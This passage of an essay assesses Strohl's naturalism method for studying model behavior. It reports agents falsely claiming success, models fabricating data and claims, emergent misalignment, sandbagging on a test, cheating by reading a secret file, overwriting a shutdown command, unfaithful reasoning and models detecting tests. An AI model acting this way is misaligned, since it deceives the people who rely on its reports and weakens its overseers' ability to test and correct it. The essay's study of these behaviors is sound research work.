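| Manager elsewhere | 2 | 8 | 20% |

She is equally likely to be tense whether or not the manager is there. The manager appears in most of her notes because they share an office. She couldn't have learned this from her notebook, since it contains only the tense moments. More notes of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and neither would more careful ones, because all 20 could already describe perfectly how she felt.

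A beeper can't simply replace the cue, because many of the experiences that interest naturalists are rare and short. A five-second feeling that occurs five times a day takes up 25 seconds out of about 16 waking hours. Six random beeps a day would catch it roughly once a year, so someone who wants to study it has to watch for it.

But the woman could use both, since Strohl already suggests random prompts from a phone app. If she wrote down where she was and who was with her at each prompt, whether or not she felt tense, she would learn what her ordinary days contain. If her manager were there at 90% of the prompts, finding the manager in 90% of her notes about tension would not suggest a link. If the manager were there at only 30% of the prompts, the same 90% would be a real association to investigate. Even then, she might just be better at noticing tension when the manager is around, because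 that is when she expects it.

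## How could the practice help someone study unfamiliar model behavior?

Strohl hoped that naturalism would help AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded Strohl $80,000 to develop a method for fields that don't yet have a settled theory, according to its grant report *May 2021* (2021). Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the decision, had met many people who found the open problems in alignment too big and ill-defined to make progress on. He thought the project would probably produce little of value but had some chance of helping a substantial number of future alignment researchers.

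In the comments under *Naturalism*, Strohl cautiously called alignment research "precisely my target for this work (eventually, probably)". The *Intro to Naturalism* essays also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, where the listing shows no comments on any of them. No alignment researcher seems to have published a full naturalist study of a model, from the first story to an experiment, so this use of the method is still only a proposal.

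In the same comments, Raemon raised the difficulty of applying the method to things that don't exist yet. Many alignment researchers worry about systems more capable than today's, which nobody can observe. They can observe current models, but they then need a separate argument that their findings will carry over to more capable ones.

Another commenter thought Chris Olah was already doing something similar in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The commenter wrote that people used to dismiss networks as masses of inscrutable numbers, but Olah scrutinized them and saw things. The comparison is fair with respect to willingness to look, but Olah and his colleagues also tested what they saw. In *Zoom In* (2020), they described neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curves. They checked this by showing the neurons artificial curves and by building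 curve detectors by hand. Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat these tests, whereas other people can't check an observation like "chest luster" this way.

Strohl advised people who had only read about neural networks to use one, for example by giving it chosen inputs and analyzing the outputs statistically. For those who already did that, Strohl suggested changing how they paid attention while doing it, such as by noticing which parts of themselves were asking the questions. Most people who study model behavior are in the second group, and they often work from transcripts, which are full records of what a model received, wrote and did in one run.

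### From a suspicious transcript to an experiment

In this invented example, Priya supervises an AI agent, a model that can edit files and run commands without asking her each time. She gives it a bug to fix. The agent edits the code and runs 40 tests, and two fail. It edits the code again, and the same two fail. It makes one more small edit, doesn't rerun the tests, and writes "Done." Priya's first thought is that the agent lied to her.

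Strohl's procedure would translate into something like this:

1. **State the current story.** Priya writes down what she already believes: "The agent lies when it can't finish a job."
2. **Choose a question.** She lists the assumptions in that sentence, including that the report was false and that the model had received the test results. She chooses "What has the model received by the time it writes 'done'?" because the transcripts can answer it.
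3. **Find where the behavior occurs in ordinary use.** She reads the last few steps of real jobs before she designs any artificial situation to tempt the agent.
4. **Watch for the urge to explain it away.** At one odd line she thinks, "Oh, that test is always flaky," and starts scrolling faster. She taps the desk, scrolls back and marks the line.
5. **Describe before labeling.** In her notes she puts "wrote 'done' after two failures", with the exact lines, and leaves out "lied".
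6. **Collect cases.** She finds every job that ended with a failing test, including those where the agent reported the failure.
7. **Experiment.** She changes one condition and sees whether the reports change.

Most of this is ordinary good research practice, which Priya could have learned without reading Strohl. Strohl's training would add the most by helping her notice the urge to explain things away. That urge is brief, frequent and occurs in her own experience, so it meets Strohl's requirements for something to watch. An accusation like "It lied" ends her curiosity as quickly as a dismissal like "that test is always flaky."

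The wording of her note matters because it affects what she checks next. "Wrote 'done' after two failures" is compatible with at least six explanations:

| What may have happened | What Priya could check |
|---|---|
| The last edit fixed the bug. | Run the tests on the final code. |
| The two tests were failing before the agent started, for unrelated reasons. | Run the tests on the original code. |
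| A logging tool cut off the test output, so the model never received the failures. | Compare the model's input with the full log. |
| Her instructions told the agent to end every job with "done". | Reread the instructions. |
| Training rewarded reports of success, so the model tends to produce them whatever the tests show. | See how often it reports success after failures it did receive. |
| The model had the failures in its input and wrote "done" so that she would accept unfinished work. | Look for a stated plan to mislead, and see whether the reports change when a false one gains nothing. |

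If she writes "lied", she has already chosen the last row, and the only hypotheses left are about the motive. Perhaps the agent was trying to avoid more work, please her, or get a good score. Those are much harder to check than whether a logging tool cut off some text.

Even the careful description involves choices. Because she already suspected something was wrong, Priya mentioned the two failures and left out the 38 tests that passed. "Lied" may also turn out to be the right word. If the agent is about to send the code to customers, she should stop it immediately and decide afterwards what to call its behavior.

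Suppose she then finds 60 jobs that ended with a failing test:

| | Wrote "done" | Reported the failure | Share "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model received the full test output | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Logging tool cut the output off | 11 | 9 | 55% |

If Priya had collected only the 15 jobs with a false "done", she would be in the same position as the woman who recorded only her tense moments at work. But she can go back and count the other jobs, because the transcripts also cover moments when nobody was watching for anything.

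She can also run an experiment that people can't run on their own temper. She restores the missing text in the 20 jobs with cut-off output, then reruns each one several times from just before the final message. If the share of false reports falls to about 10%, the logging tool explains most of the difference. She would still need to explain the four cases in which the model received the failures and wrote "done" anyway.

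### What people found by looking around first

Real agents produce reports like the one in the example. The AI Village project gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access, a group chat and open-ended goals, and lets the public watch. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 reporting that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. Claude Opus 4 made a superficial attempt to test a web page, gave up and reported success. Tekofsky declines to call such reports lies, because nobody knows what the models intended.

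The transcripts show how one false claim developed. Several Claude models were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over tens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof", with nothing to reconcile them. Researchers could remove one of the two entries and see what Opus 4.1 claims in its next email, since the entries alone don't settle what happened.

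Another model, OpenAI's o3, often made viewers feel that it must be deceiving them. Tekofsky noticed that o3 had once got stuck making a Twitter account and invented a placeholder name and password. This suggested that o3 makes up placeholder data, and that when its memory is compressed, it loses the information that the data was made up. Tekofsky compared o3 with the other models in the Village and found that it did this far more. The article doesn't give the counts, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was.

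Observations like these led the team to search systematically. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. In the earlier article, Tekofsky had written that the team hadn't noticed any such cases. That isn't surprising, because only about one in 1,700 summaries contained one, and someone who read 500 at random would have about a 75% chance of finding none. Casual watching gave the team a good question, but they needed the search to answer it. The search counted only stated intentions, so it left out false claims like the ones about Heifer, where the team found no such statement.

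The best-known discovery of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found it while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. Betley called it a "totally accidental finding". They had trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, without labeling the flaws. When they asked a model to rate the security of its own code out of 100, it answered 15, and when they then asked it to rate its own alignment, it answered 40.

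The researchers investigated the low rating. Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. If they had stopped there, they might have dismissed the rating, because people usually expect a misaligned model to comply with dangerous requests. But they went on to ask innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored and what the model thought about AI and humans. Some answers recommended taking expired medication or enslaving humanity.

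They measured how often this happened only after that. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The gap shows why researchers have to count beyond the examples that first caught their attention. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers.

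The finding has held up in newer models. For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained four models from OpenAI and the Qwen family on the same insecure code, and trained matched versions on secure code for comparison. They asked each version eight open-ended questions from Betley's study, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after the insecure-code training. Betley's exploratory questions have become a standard test, which makes results comparable but also means that later researchers often examine the same behaviors as Betley's team.

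This case also counts against a strict version of Strohl's advice about habitats. Very few people use a model trained on insecure code, so a naturalist who read only transcripts of ordinary use would probably never have seen emergent misalignment. The researchers had to create the conditions for it first. Their work resembled naturalism in that they followed up an odd answer with questions that their existing idea of misalignment didn't suggest.

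In the third case, Kyle Fish, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked around deliberately. He connected pairs of Claude models and gave them almost no instructions, because he wanted to lead them as little as possible. He had already built tools to sort the conversations by topic and mood. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Fish and Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, recall that nearly every conversation followed the same path. The models soon began discussing consciousness, then expressed gratitude, and ended in something like religious bliss. Fish spent "one surreal night" reading the transcripts. Both researchers had seen similar conversations online and had assumed that producing them took much more steering. Bowman had written prompts meant to produce the darker, prophetic conversations he had seen, but got almost none.

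The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a document describing the model and its tests, reports that researchers counted uses of the word "consciousness" in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. When the researchers let the models end the conversation, the models did so after about seven turns, usually before the blissful part. In automated safety tests where the model had a specific task, sometimes a harmful one, it still reached the blissful state within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

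The researchers had recorded the order of events, not just the label "spiritual bliss", and this made it possible to question one explanation of the behavior. The writer Scott Alexander had suggested a feedback loop in which each model slightly exaggerates the other's warmth and openness. Bowman thought this was about right. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that such a loop should make the conversations more and more manic, but they calm down and end in near silence. Fish agreed that a simple version of the loop would have predicted a straighter path.

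None of these people were following Strohl's method, and nobody has compared their approach with a more conventional one. They are also known because they found something. Other researchers have presumably spent nights reading transcripts, found nothing of interest, and received no press coverage. So the cases show that open-ended looking can lead to a measurable finding, but not how often it does.

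### Is there time to be patient?

Strohl's course took about three months. In the nine months from April to December 2025, the AI Village ran 19 models, seven of them versions of Claude. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly invented resources such as a phone or a budget, and that the team eventually removed it from the Village. She also reports that GPT-5.2 hasn't shown the same failures. Someone who spent three months studying how o3 invented resources could have ended up with an excellent description of a model that people were about to stop using.

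The self-conversations have changed too. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests with 200 conversations per model, found that consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, at about 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. The 35% figure is consistent with the system card, where the word "consciousness" appeared in every Opus 4 conversation, because a conversation can mention consciousness and mainly be about something else. The original description went out of date within a few model releases, but the set-up could still be used, so patient observation is more useful when it produces a test that others can run on the next model.

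Collecting cases is also much faster with models than with people. Someone who studies their own defensiveness has to wait for a colleague to criticize them, but Fish could generate hundreds of conversations and read them in a night. If a pattern is as strong as the one he found, weeks of watching are unnecessary. But those weeks might give the researcher's own concepts time to change between readings, as happened to Strohl in the study of "Hug the Query". It is unknown whether that is worth the delay when someone is reading transcripts.

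Like Strohl, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, puts exploration before hypothesis testing. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides research into exploring, understanding and distilling. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing hypotheses when they are still exploring and don't yet know the right questions. But Nanda judges exploration by how quickly a researcher learns, and recommends many small, fast experiments, while Strohl leaves experiments until last.

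Nanda's pace seems better for studying a quirk of one model, because experiments take little effort and the model may soon be gone. Strohl's pace makes more sense for behavior that recurs from model to model, such as overstated success, which Tekofsky found in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. A researcher could study that behavior for a year and lose little when one model replaced another, but they would need to watch many separate runs. The Village keeps only one running copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and Tekofsky warns that this makes it impossible to tell a model's habits from the effects of whatever is in its notes.

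The closest thing to natural history in this area may be writing by people who watch the AI Village for its own sake. In February 2026, the Village's blog published a guest post, described as "field notes", by Christine Kozobarich about two Gemini models.

### Letting another model do the reading

Anthropic sampled 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 with real users to look for signs of distress or happiness. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to screen the conversations and group them by apparent cause. Clio flagged 1,382 (0.55%) for signs of distress and 1,787 (0.71%) for signs of extreme happiness.

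A person reading 500 randomly chosen conversations by hand could expect to find about three with signs of distress, too few to sort into causes. With more than a thousand such conversations, Anthropic could report that the most common cause was repeated requests for harmful or graphic content, and that failure at technical tasks was another.

But someone has to choose what to screen for in advance. This screen covered distress and happiness, so it would have missed a conversation that was strange in some other way or that contained a false "done". A person reading the same transcripts for signs of distress might at least have noticed the strange one.

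The screen also produces labels before any researcher has read a description. Another Claude model wrote the names and summaries of Clio's groups. One summary includes the claim that the assistant "experienced significant distress" after repeatedly giving inaccurate technical assessments. Anthropic's researchers are more careful, writing of "apparent distress" and saying that any connection with real experience is unclear. Someone who saw only the summary would start with an interpretation, as with the word "lied". They would do better to retrieve the exact lines that triggered the flag and write their own description before looking at the label.

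Averages can also mislead. In the 200 self-conversations, Claude Opus 4 used the spiral emoji 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total, and more than four-fifths of the conversations contained none. Readers can tell that spirals were not a regular feature only because Anthropic published the maximum and the share of conversations containing the emoji alongside the average.

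A researcher can combine the two kinds of reading by letting the tool search everything and then reading some of what it didn't flag. This can take a lot of reading. Suppose someone reads 100 random conversations that Clio passed over and finds no distress in any of them. The statistical limit is then about 3%, so roughly 7,500 unflagged conversations could still contain distress, more than five times as many as Clio found. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or about 250 conversations, they would have to read 3,000 and still find no distress, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

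## How can patient observation of a model mislead?

In a comment under *Naturalism*, Strohl thought it was hard to cheat at studying newts, and compared living among designed things to being in a room lined with mirrors. Strohl also ranked things by how much human design went into them. Newts, meteorites and the Mariana Trench contain almost none, a stoneware vase or the programming language Python falls in between, and Facebook, novels and opera overtures are nearly all design.

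Language models are hard to place on this scale. Developers train them on a huge amount of human writing, then train them again to give answers that people like. Unlike a novel, a model also adapts to whoever is typing. But nobody designed most of the details of a model's behavior, and it often surprises the people who built it, as when models trained on insecure code began recommending expired medication. The transcript contains a model's exact words, and observers can run the model again, so it is fairly hard for them to cheat about what it did. But they can very easily cheat about why it did it, since almost any motive they might think of already appears in the writing the model learned from.

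### Reading motives into anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. (A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have.) The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers, who raised her like a child, recorded her most impressive signs but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

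Herb Terrace, who trained a chimpanzee called Nim, had hoped to take him to Africa as an interpreter. But Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and after many hours of watching the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange. People had similarly believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, when he was responding to his trainer's breathing.

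Washoe's trainers watched her for years and still made this error, so patience doesn't prevent it. Terrace did better because he kept the dull interactions along with the striking ones and asked what else could produce the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think that much research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its results. One example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models working on math problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as telling a model to recommend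 one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If models waver as much over dessert, their behavior in the shutdown study isn't good evidence that they want to survive.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues ran controls of this kind in *Why did my model do that*. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 took a math test and found a document saying that if it scored above 50%, its developers would make it unlearn what it knew and wouldn't deploy it. R1 sometimes answered badly on purpose. This looks like self-preservation, but its written reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. When the researchers made clear that the user didn't but left the threat in place, the deliberate mistakes largely disappeared. The same changes had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3.

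Controls can also support the more striking interpretation. The same team asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. One of the company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor and target a population. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced that file with a mundane one.

Alignment researchers have accepted much of the critique, but with two reservations. One is that an anecdote can be enough to refute a claim. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, a single transcript of blackmail can prove the developer wrong without a control group. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a transcript to a tennis player calling an opponent's good serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. People can tell which only by watching more calls. Both points are right, because one transcript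 can show that something happened but not why or how often.

The other reservation is about words like "pretend" and "want". Summerfield and colleagues distrust them because a model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one. But users mostly interact with one role, the helpful assistant, so they have good reason to care what that character will do. It is also hard to define deception without mentioning beliefs, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. Summerfield and colleagues would still allow such words, but they ask researchers to show that a model represents the facts accurately while it gives false information. That seems a reasonable requirement for claiming that a model lied.

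Observers can also be too reluctant to see a mind. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how fear of anthropomorphism long led scientists to deny that animals had complex minds. Even naturalists who closely watched sophisticated behavior in the wild tended to explain it with the theory they already held, that animals act on instinct.

### Getting one's own ideas back

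Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training on human preferences is probably part of the cause. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons between answers, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%.

Open agreement is easy to notice, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists less obvious forms of it. A model may leave out an awkward concern, hedge in favor of the user's view, or match how certain the user sounds. Suppose an observer asks cautiously, "Do you ever feel trapped?" and the model writes, "In some sense, perhaps." The observer may record a reluctant confession when the model has only matched the question's caution.

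Long conversations give a model more of the user's views to match. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreement from excessive mirroring of a user's whole perspective. Mirroring is the greater danger for a naturalist, who may spend an evening explaining a perspective and then find that the model expresses it too. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which models adopted users' factual errors and compounded them over several turns. Most tests have used short exchanges, though. *SPINE* (2026) extended its tests to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply, but a curious observer could easily continue longer.

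Models don't simply reflect whatever people show them. In the voice conversations studied for *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model argued for particular positions without being told to, even when this meant disagreeing with the person. It was also often sycophantic, which affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their opinions. A model may also change its answer because it was already unsure. *FIGS* (2026) points out that many earlier tests didn't separate acknowledging a person's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim.

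One conversation, however long, can't show which parts of the model's answers came from the observer and which from the model. To separate them, the observer can start the same conversation afresh in three versions, one hinting at yes, one hinting at no, and one with no hint. Suppose the model says it feels trapped in 70% of the conversations that hint at yes, 5% of those that hint at no, and 10% of the neutral ones. Most of the 70% then comes from the hint, but the 10% needs another explanation because those conversations contained no hint.

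### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to read this like a diary. Chen and colleagues tested how complete it is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, for example in the question's metadata. The hint frequently made models switch to the answer it pointed to. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of cases. (Elsewhere in their paper they reverse this figure and say that models left the hint out 20–30% of the time, but Chen and colleagues found that models usually left it out.)

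A model's reasoning can omit a hint without any attempt to hide it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention that position affected their choice of stockings, but they weren't hiding it. Summerfield and colleagues add that nobody knows how often a model's reasoning should mention a hint if nothing is wrong.

Researchers have found similar gaps without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

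The source of a cue matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with cues in the output of a tool, such as a file or a search result. Kimi K2.6's written reasoning committed to following the cue about 21 percentage points more often when the cue was in the user's message, and GLM 5.2's did so about 7 points more often. This is a problem for anyone who studies agents, because agents get much of their information through tools.

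A model's stated reasons can also be real but mislead an observer about which one matters most. Singh and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 attach a note explaining each change to the investor email. Kimi cited protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97%, and ethics in 84%. When the researchers changed the file to describe surveillance of vehicles instead of people, which removed most of the ethical problem, warnings fell from 65% to 35%. When they wrote in the file that investors faced no risk, warnings fell only to 54%. Kimi gave ethics least often of the three reasons, but the ethical content had the largest effect.

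Even so, an observer shouldn't ignore written reasoning, since R1's reasoning suggested that R1 was confused. *Model Incrimination* recommends using the reasoning to generate hypotheses and then changing the environment to test them. Anthropic does something similar with an automated system that investigates odd behavior by writing an explanation and running experiments on the prompt. Anthropic's researchers found many of the explanations compelling, but they evaluate only the measured results of the experiments.

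### When a model can tell that it is a test

A naturalist tries to watch an animal where it lives. The equivalent for a model is ordinary use, but much of what researchers read comes from tests, and models can often tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.89, which means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

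The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show that a model would think of this unprompted, or act on it. Summerfield and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier study. They wrote that a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't therefore know whether its own computer is indoors.

Observers also can't rely on a model's output to mention that something looks like a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones. But when they gave the models prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of recognizing it. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would produce a remark about being tested.

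The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences about being tested roughly a third of the way through the reasoning of eight open models, and the models' answers hardly changed. Inserting the same kind of sentence at the start shifted answers to political questions toward noncommittal ones by 11.3 percentage points. Knecht and colleagues think models may settle on an answer early and remark on the test afterwards. They looked only at what models wrote, so their results don't rule out an effect of recognition that never appears in the text.

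Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a contrary result from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed some internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model remarked on being tested much less often and behaved worse. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. But suspicion of fake content could make a model careful for other reasons, so the suppression may have removed more than test recognition. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

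Where privacy rules allow, an observer can avoid some of this by reading transcripts of ordinary use. Someone who has to build a test can start from real files and requests, then check whether the behavior is as common in runs where the model mentions a test as in runs where it doesn't. In the investor email case, the behavior was as common in both groups of Kimi K2.5 runs. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since Kimi may have recognized the test in some runs without mentioning it.

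### How much can fifty transcripts show?

If a model shows a behavior in 2% of independent runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it. They would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If an observer reads 50 transcripts and never sees a behavior, the behavior could still be fairly common. A model that did it 6% of the time would produce 50 clean transcripts in a row about one time in twenty, so 6% is roughly the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of transcripts gives a quick estimate of this bound. If the behavior appears once in 50 transcripts, the estimate is hardly more precise, with a 95% range of about 0.05% to 11%.

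These figures hold only if the runs are independent. In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, Kimi K2.5 had to guess a secret number and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers then kept only the first paragraph of one of those six runs and had the model continue from there repeatedly. It cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. Someone who found one strange transcript and kept rerunning it from near the beginning could conclude that the model cheats 86% of the time, when the rate from a fresh start was about 6%.

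Memorable transcripts mislead more than a small random sample would, because people choose them for being unusual. Suppose users have a million conversations with a model in one day, and ten contain a plea not to be switched off. All ten may end up on social media, but somebody who reads them still knows nothing about the other 999,990 conversations. If a thousand conversations contained such a plea, that person might see the same ten posts, since people don't share a thousand versions of the same thing. Observers make the same selection in their private notes when they write down only what seemed strange.

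### Checks that keep the value of looking

Suppose Priya warns her coding agent that she may switch to another model, and in one transcript it writes, "Please give me one more chance." She suspects it is afraid of being replaced. Whether it is afraid is a good question, and she can investigate it without trusting her first impression.

Before reading anything else, she writes down what will count as a plea. Then she runs 300 new jobs from the beginning, all with the warning, and leaves out the transcript that gave her the idea. Six of the 300 contain a plea, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

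Next, she runs 300 control jobs without the warning and finds no pleas. If the warning made no difference, all six pleas would end up in one group only about 3% of the time, so the warning probably matters. But that doesn't show the agent is afraid. In another control, she tells it that the office may replace its old printer. If the agent pleads for the printer too, it may just be continuing a familiar kind of scene.

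A colleague who doesn't know what Priya suspects then reads a shuffled selection of transcripts, with the warnings and the printer removed, and notes anything odd. If he marks the same passages, she can be more confident that she hasn't stretched her definition of a plea. His agreement is weaker evidence about motive, because he is also human and may hear fear in the same words.

Finally, she writes a line about every run, including the 294 in which she gave the warning and the agent didn't plead. She needs those runs to calculate the 2%, and they may also show how the agent usually reacts. If it responded to the warning in 200 of them by writing careful notes for its replacement, she would have missed that by recording only the strange moments.

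## Can the claims made for the practice be tested?

A researcher like Priya can check whether her agent pleads more often when she warns it. That check wouldn't show whether practicing naturalism would make her better at noticing such things, and there seem to be no controlled studies of the method.

*Intro to Naturalism* explicitly offers no evidence and doesn't say what would change Strohl's mind. Strohl's later review of the sequence supplies neither. In the review, after two more years of work, Strohl calls the defining sentence accurate and nearly complete. But Strohl had never said what would count against it, so it is hard to know whether that work could have exposed a mistake. Strohl does imagine a larger project that would thoroughly test the approach in many fields, if it were funded.

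### Four claims and what would count against them

The defining sentence is hard to test as it stands because "knowing" has such a demanding meaning. If someone learned a subject from a textbook in a week, a defender could always reply that they hadn't reached deep mastery. But anyone who recommends the practice to a researcher relies on narrower claims, and those are testable:

| Claim | What would count against it |
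|---|---|
| The training improves observation. | Trained people describe an unfamiliar thing no more accurately than people who spent the same hours on something else. |
| Observing first leads to better hypotheses. | People who write down explanations immediately find the right one just as often in the same time. |
| The gains carry over to research. | People who have become better at watching newts, or their own reactions, are no better at working out why a model behaves oddly. |
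| Patience is necessary. | People who do all the exercises in one week do as well as people who spread them over three months. |

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Someone might learn to see moss in great detail without changing how they debug software. Observing first might help people with no training, in which case a one-line instruction could replace the course.

Strohl writes that the whole approach "depends fundamentally on patience." The table uses calendar time because it is easy to measure. But Strohl counts openness and thoroughness as part of patience, and a person could show both in a single long day. A defender should therefore say before any test whether taking weeks is itself supposed to matter.

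### What students and readers report

In *Getting Started With Naturalism*, Strohl quotes a student who had just finished the nature course. The student reported having new skills, feeling able to construct exercises alone, and knowing better what it looks like to "get in touch with the world." This is the independence Strohl hoped the course would produce. But the student only described feeling capable, and Strohl doesn't report anything the student went on to do with the skills.

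Strohl also says that people who learn the basics on low-stakes subjects tend to avoid the common pitfalls later, and can "almost guarantee" that the 2023 essays will be easier to follow after the course. The second claim is one of the few predictions in Strohl's writing that someone could check fairly easily, by giving the essays to people who have taken the course and people who haven't. They would have to assign people to the course at random, because anyone who chooses to spend a month on Strohl's exercises, and finishes, probably already likes how Strohl explains things.

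Some of the stories in the essays can't count as evidence. In a footnote, Strohl warns that the example of the person studying comparative advantage is "somewhat fictionalized," as are many of the examples after it. This is normal in a teaching text, but it means readers can't add up the successes and failures. The published log of the "Hug the Query" study is much better evidence.

Reviewers on LessWrong have been generous. One tentatively gave the 2023 sequence a strong positive vote, calling it a serious attempt to help people generate true hypotheses rather than evaluate ones they already have. This reviewer had attended a short workshop with Strohl but hadn't yet read the whole sequence. Another praised the 2022 essays for being legible and welcoming to people who aren't typical LessWrong readers.

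Other readers couldn't follow the essays. Under one from 2023, a reader who had gone through both sequences wrote that they had tried in earnest and found nothing beyond the advice to pay attention and notice things. Strohl's older essays on noticing had resonated with this reader, who wanted to use the strategies in research. A second reader found the essays odd and sometimes off-putting. They first blamed a lack of concrete examples, then began to suspect that their own mind worked very differently from Strohl's.

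Strohl guessed that this was a common reaction and replied at length, explaining that the essay was about paying attention to particular things, using particular strategies to choose them, and making careful guesses about what one will notice. The first reader answered that they understood this but wanted to learn how to do it. Raemon, who got more out of the essays, had a related worry. Many of the examples felt specific to Strohl, so it was hard to tell which parts belonged to the technique and which were there because Strohl had written it.

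These failures don't refute the method, since Strohl never expected people to learn it just by reading, but a fair test has to count them. Suppose 40 people start a course, 20 finish, and 16 of those say that they now observe better. The success rate is 80% among finishers but 40% among everyone who started. Some of the 16 might have said the same after a month of birdwatching, or after a month of being asked every week whether they were observing better. To find out how many, researchers need a comparison group, and they need to assign people to the groups at random, because people who sign up for a course on observation may already be improving.

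### Hypotheses and the hidden gorilla

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, the biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020) describe the experiment closest to Strohl's claim about hypotheses. They invented a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

They gave the data to two groups of students. One group had to consider three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and say whether they could draw any other conclusions. The other group had to answer only one question, "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

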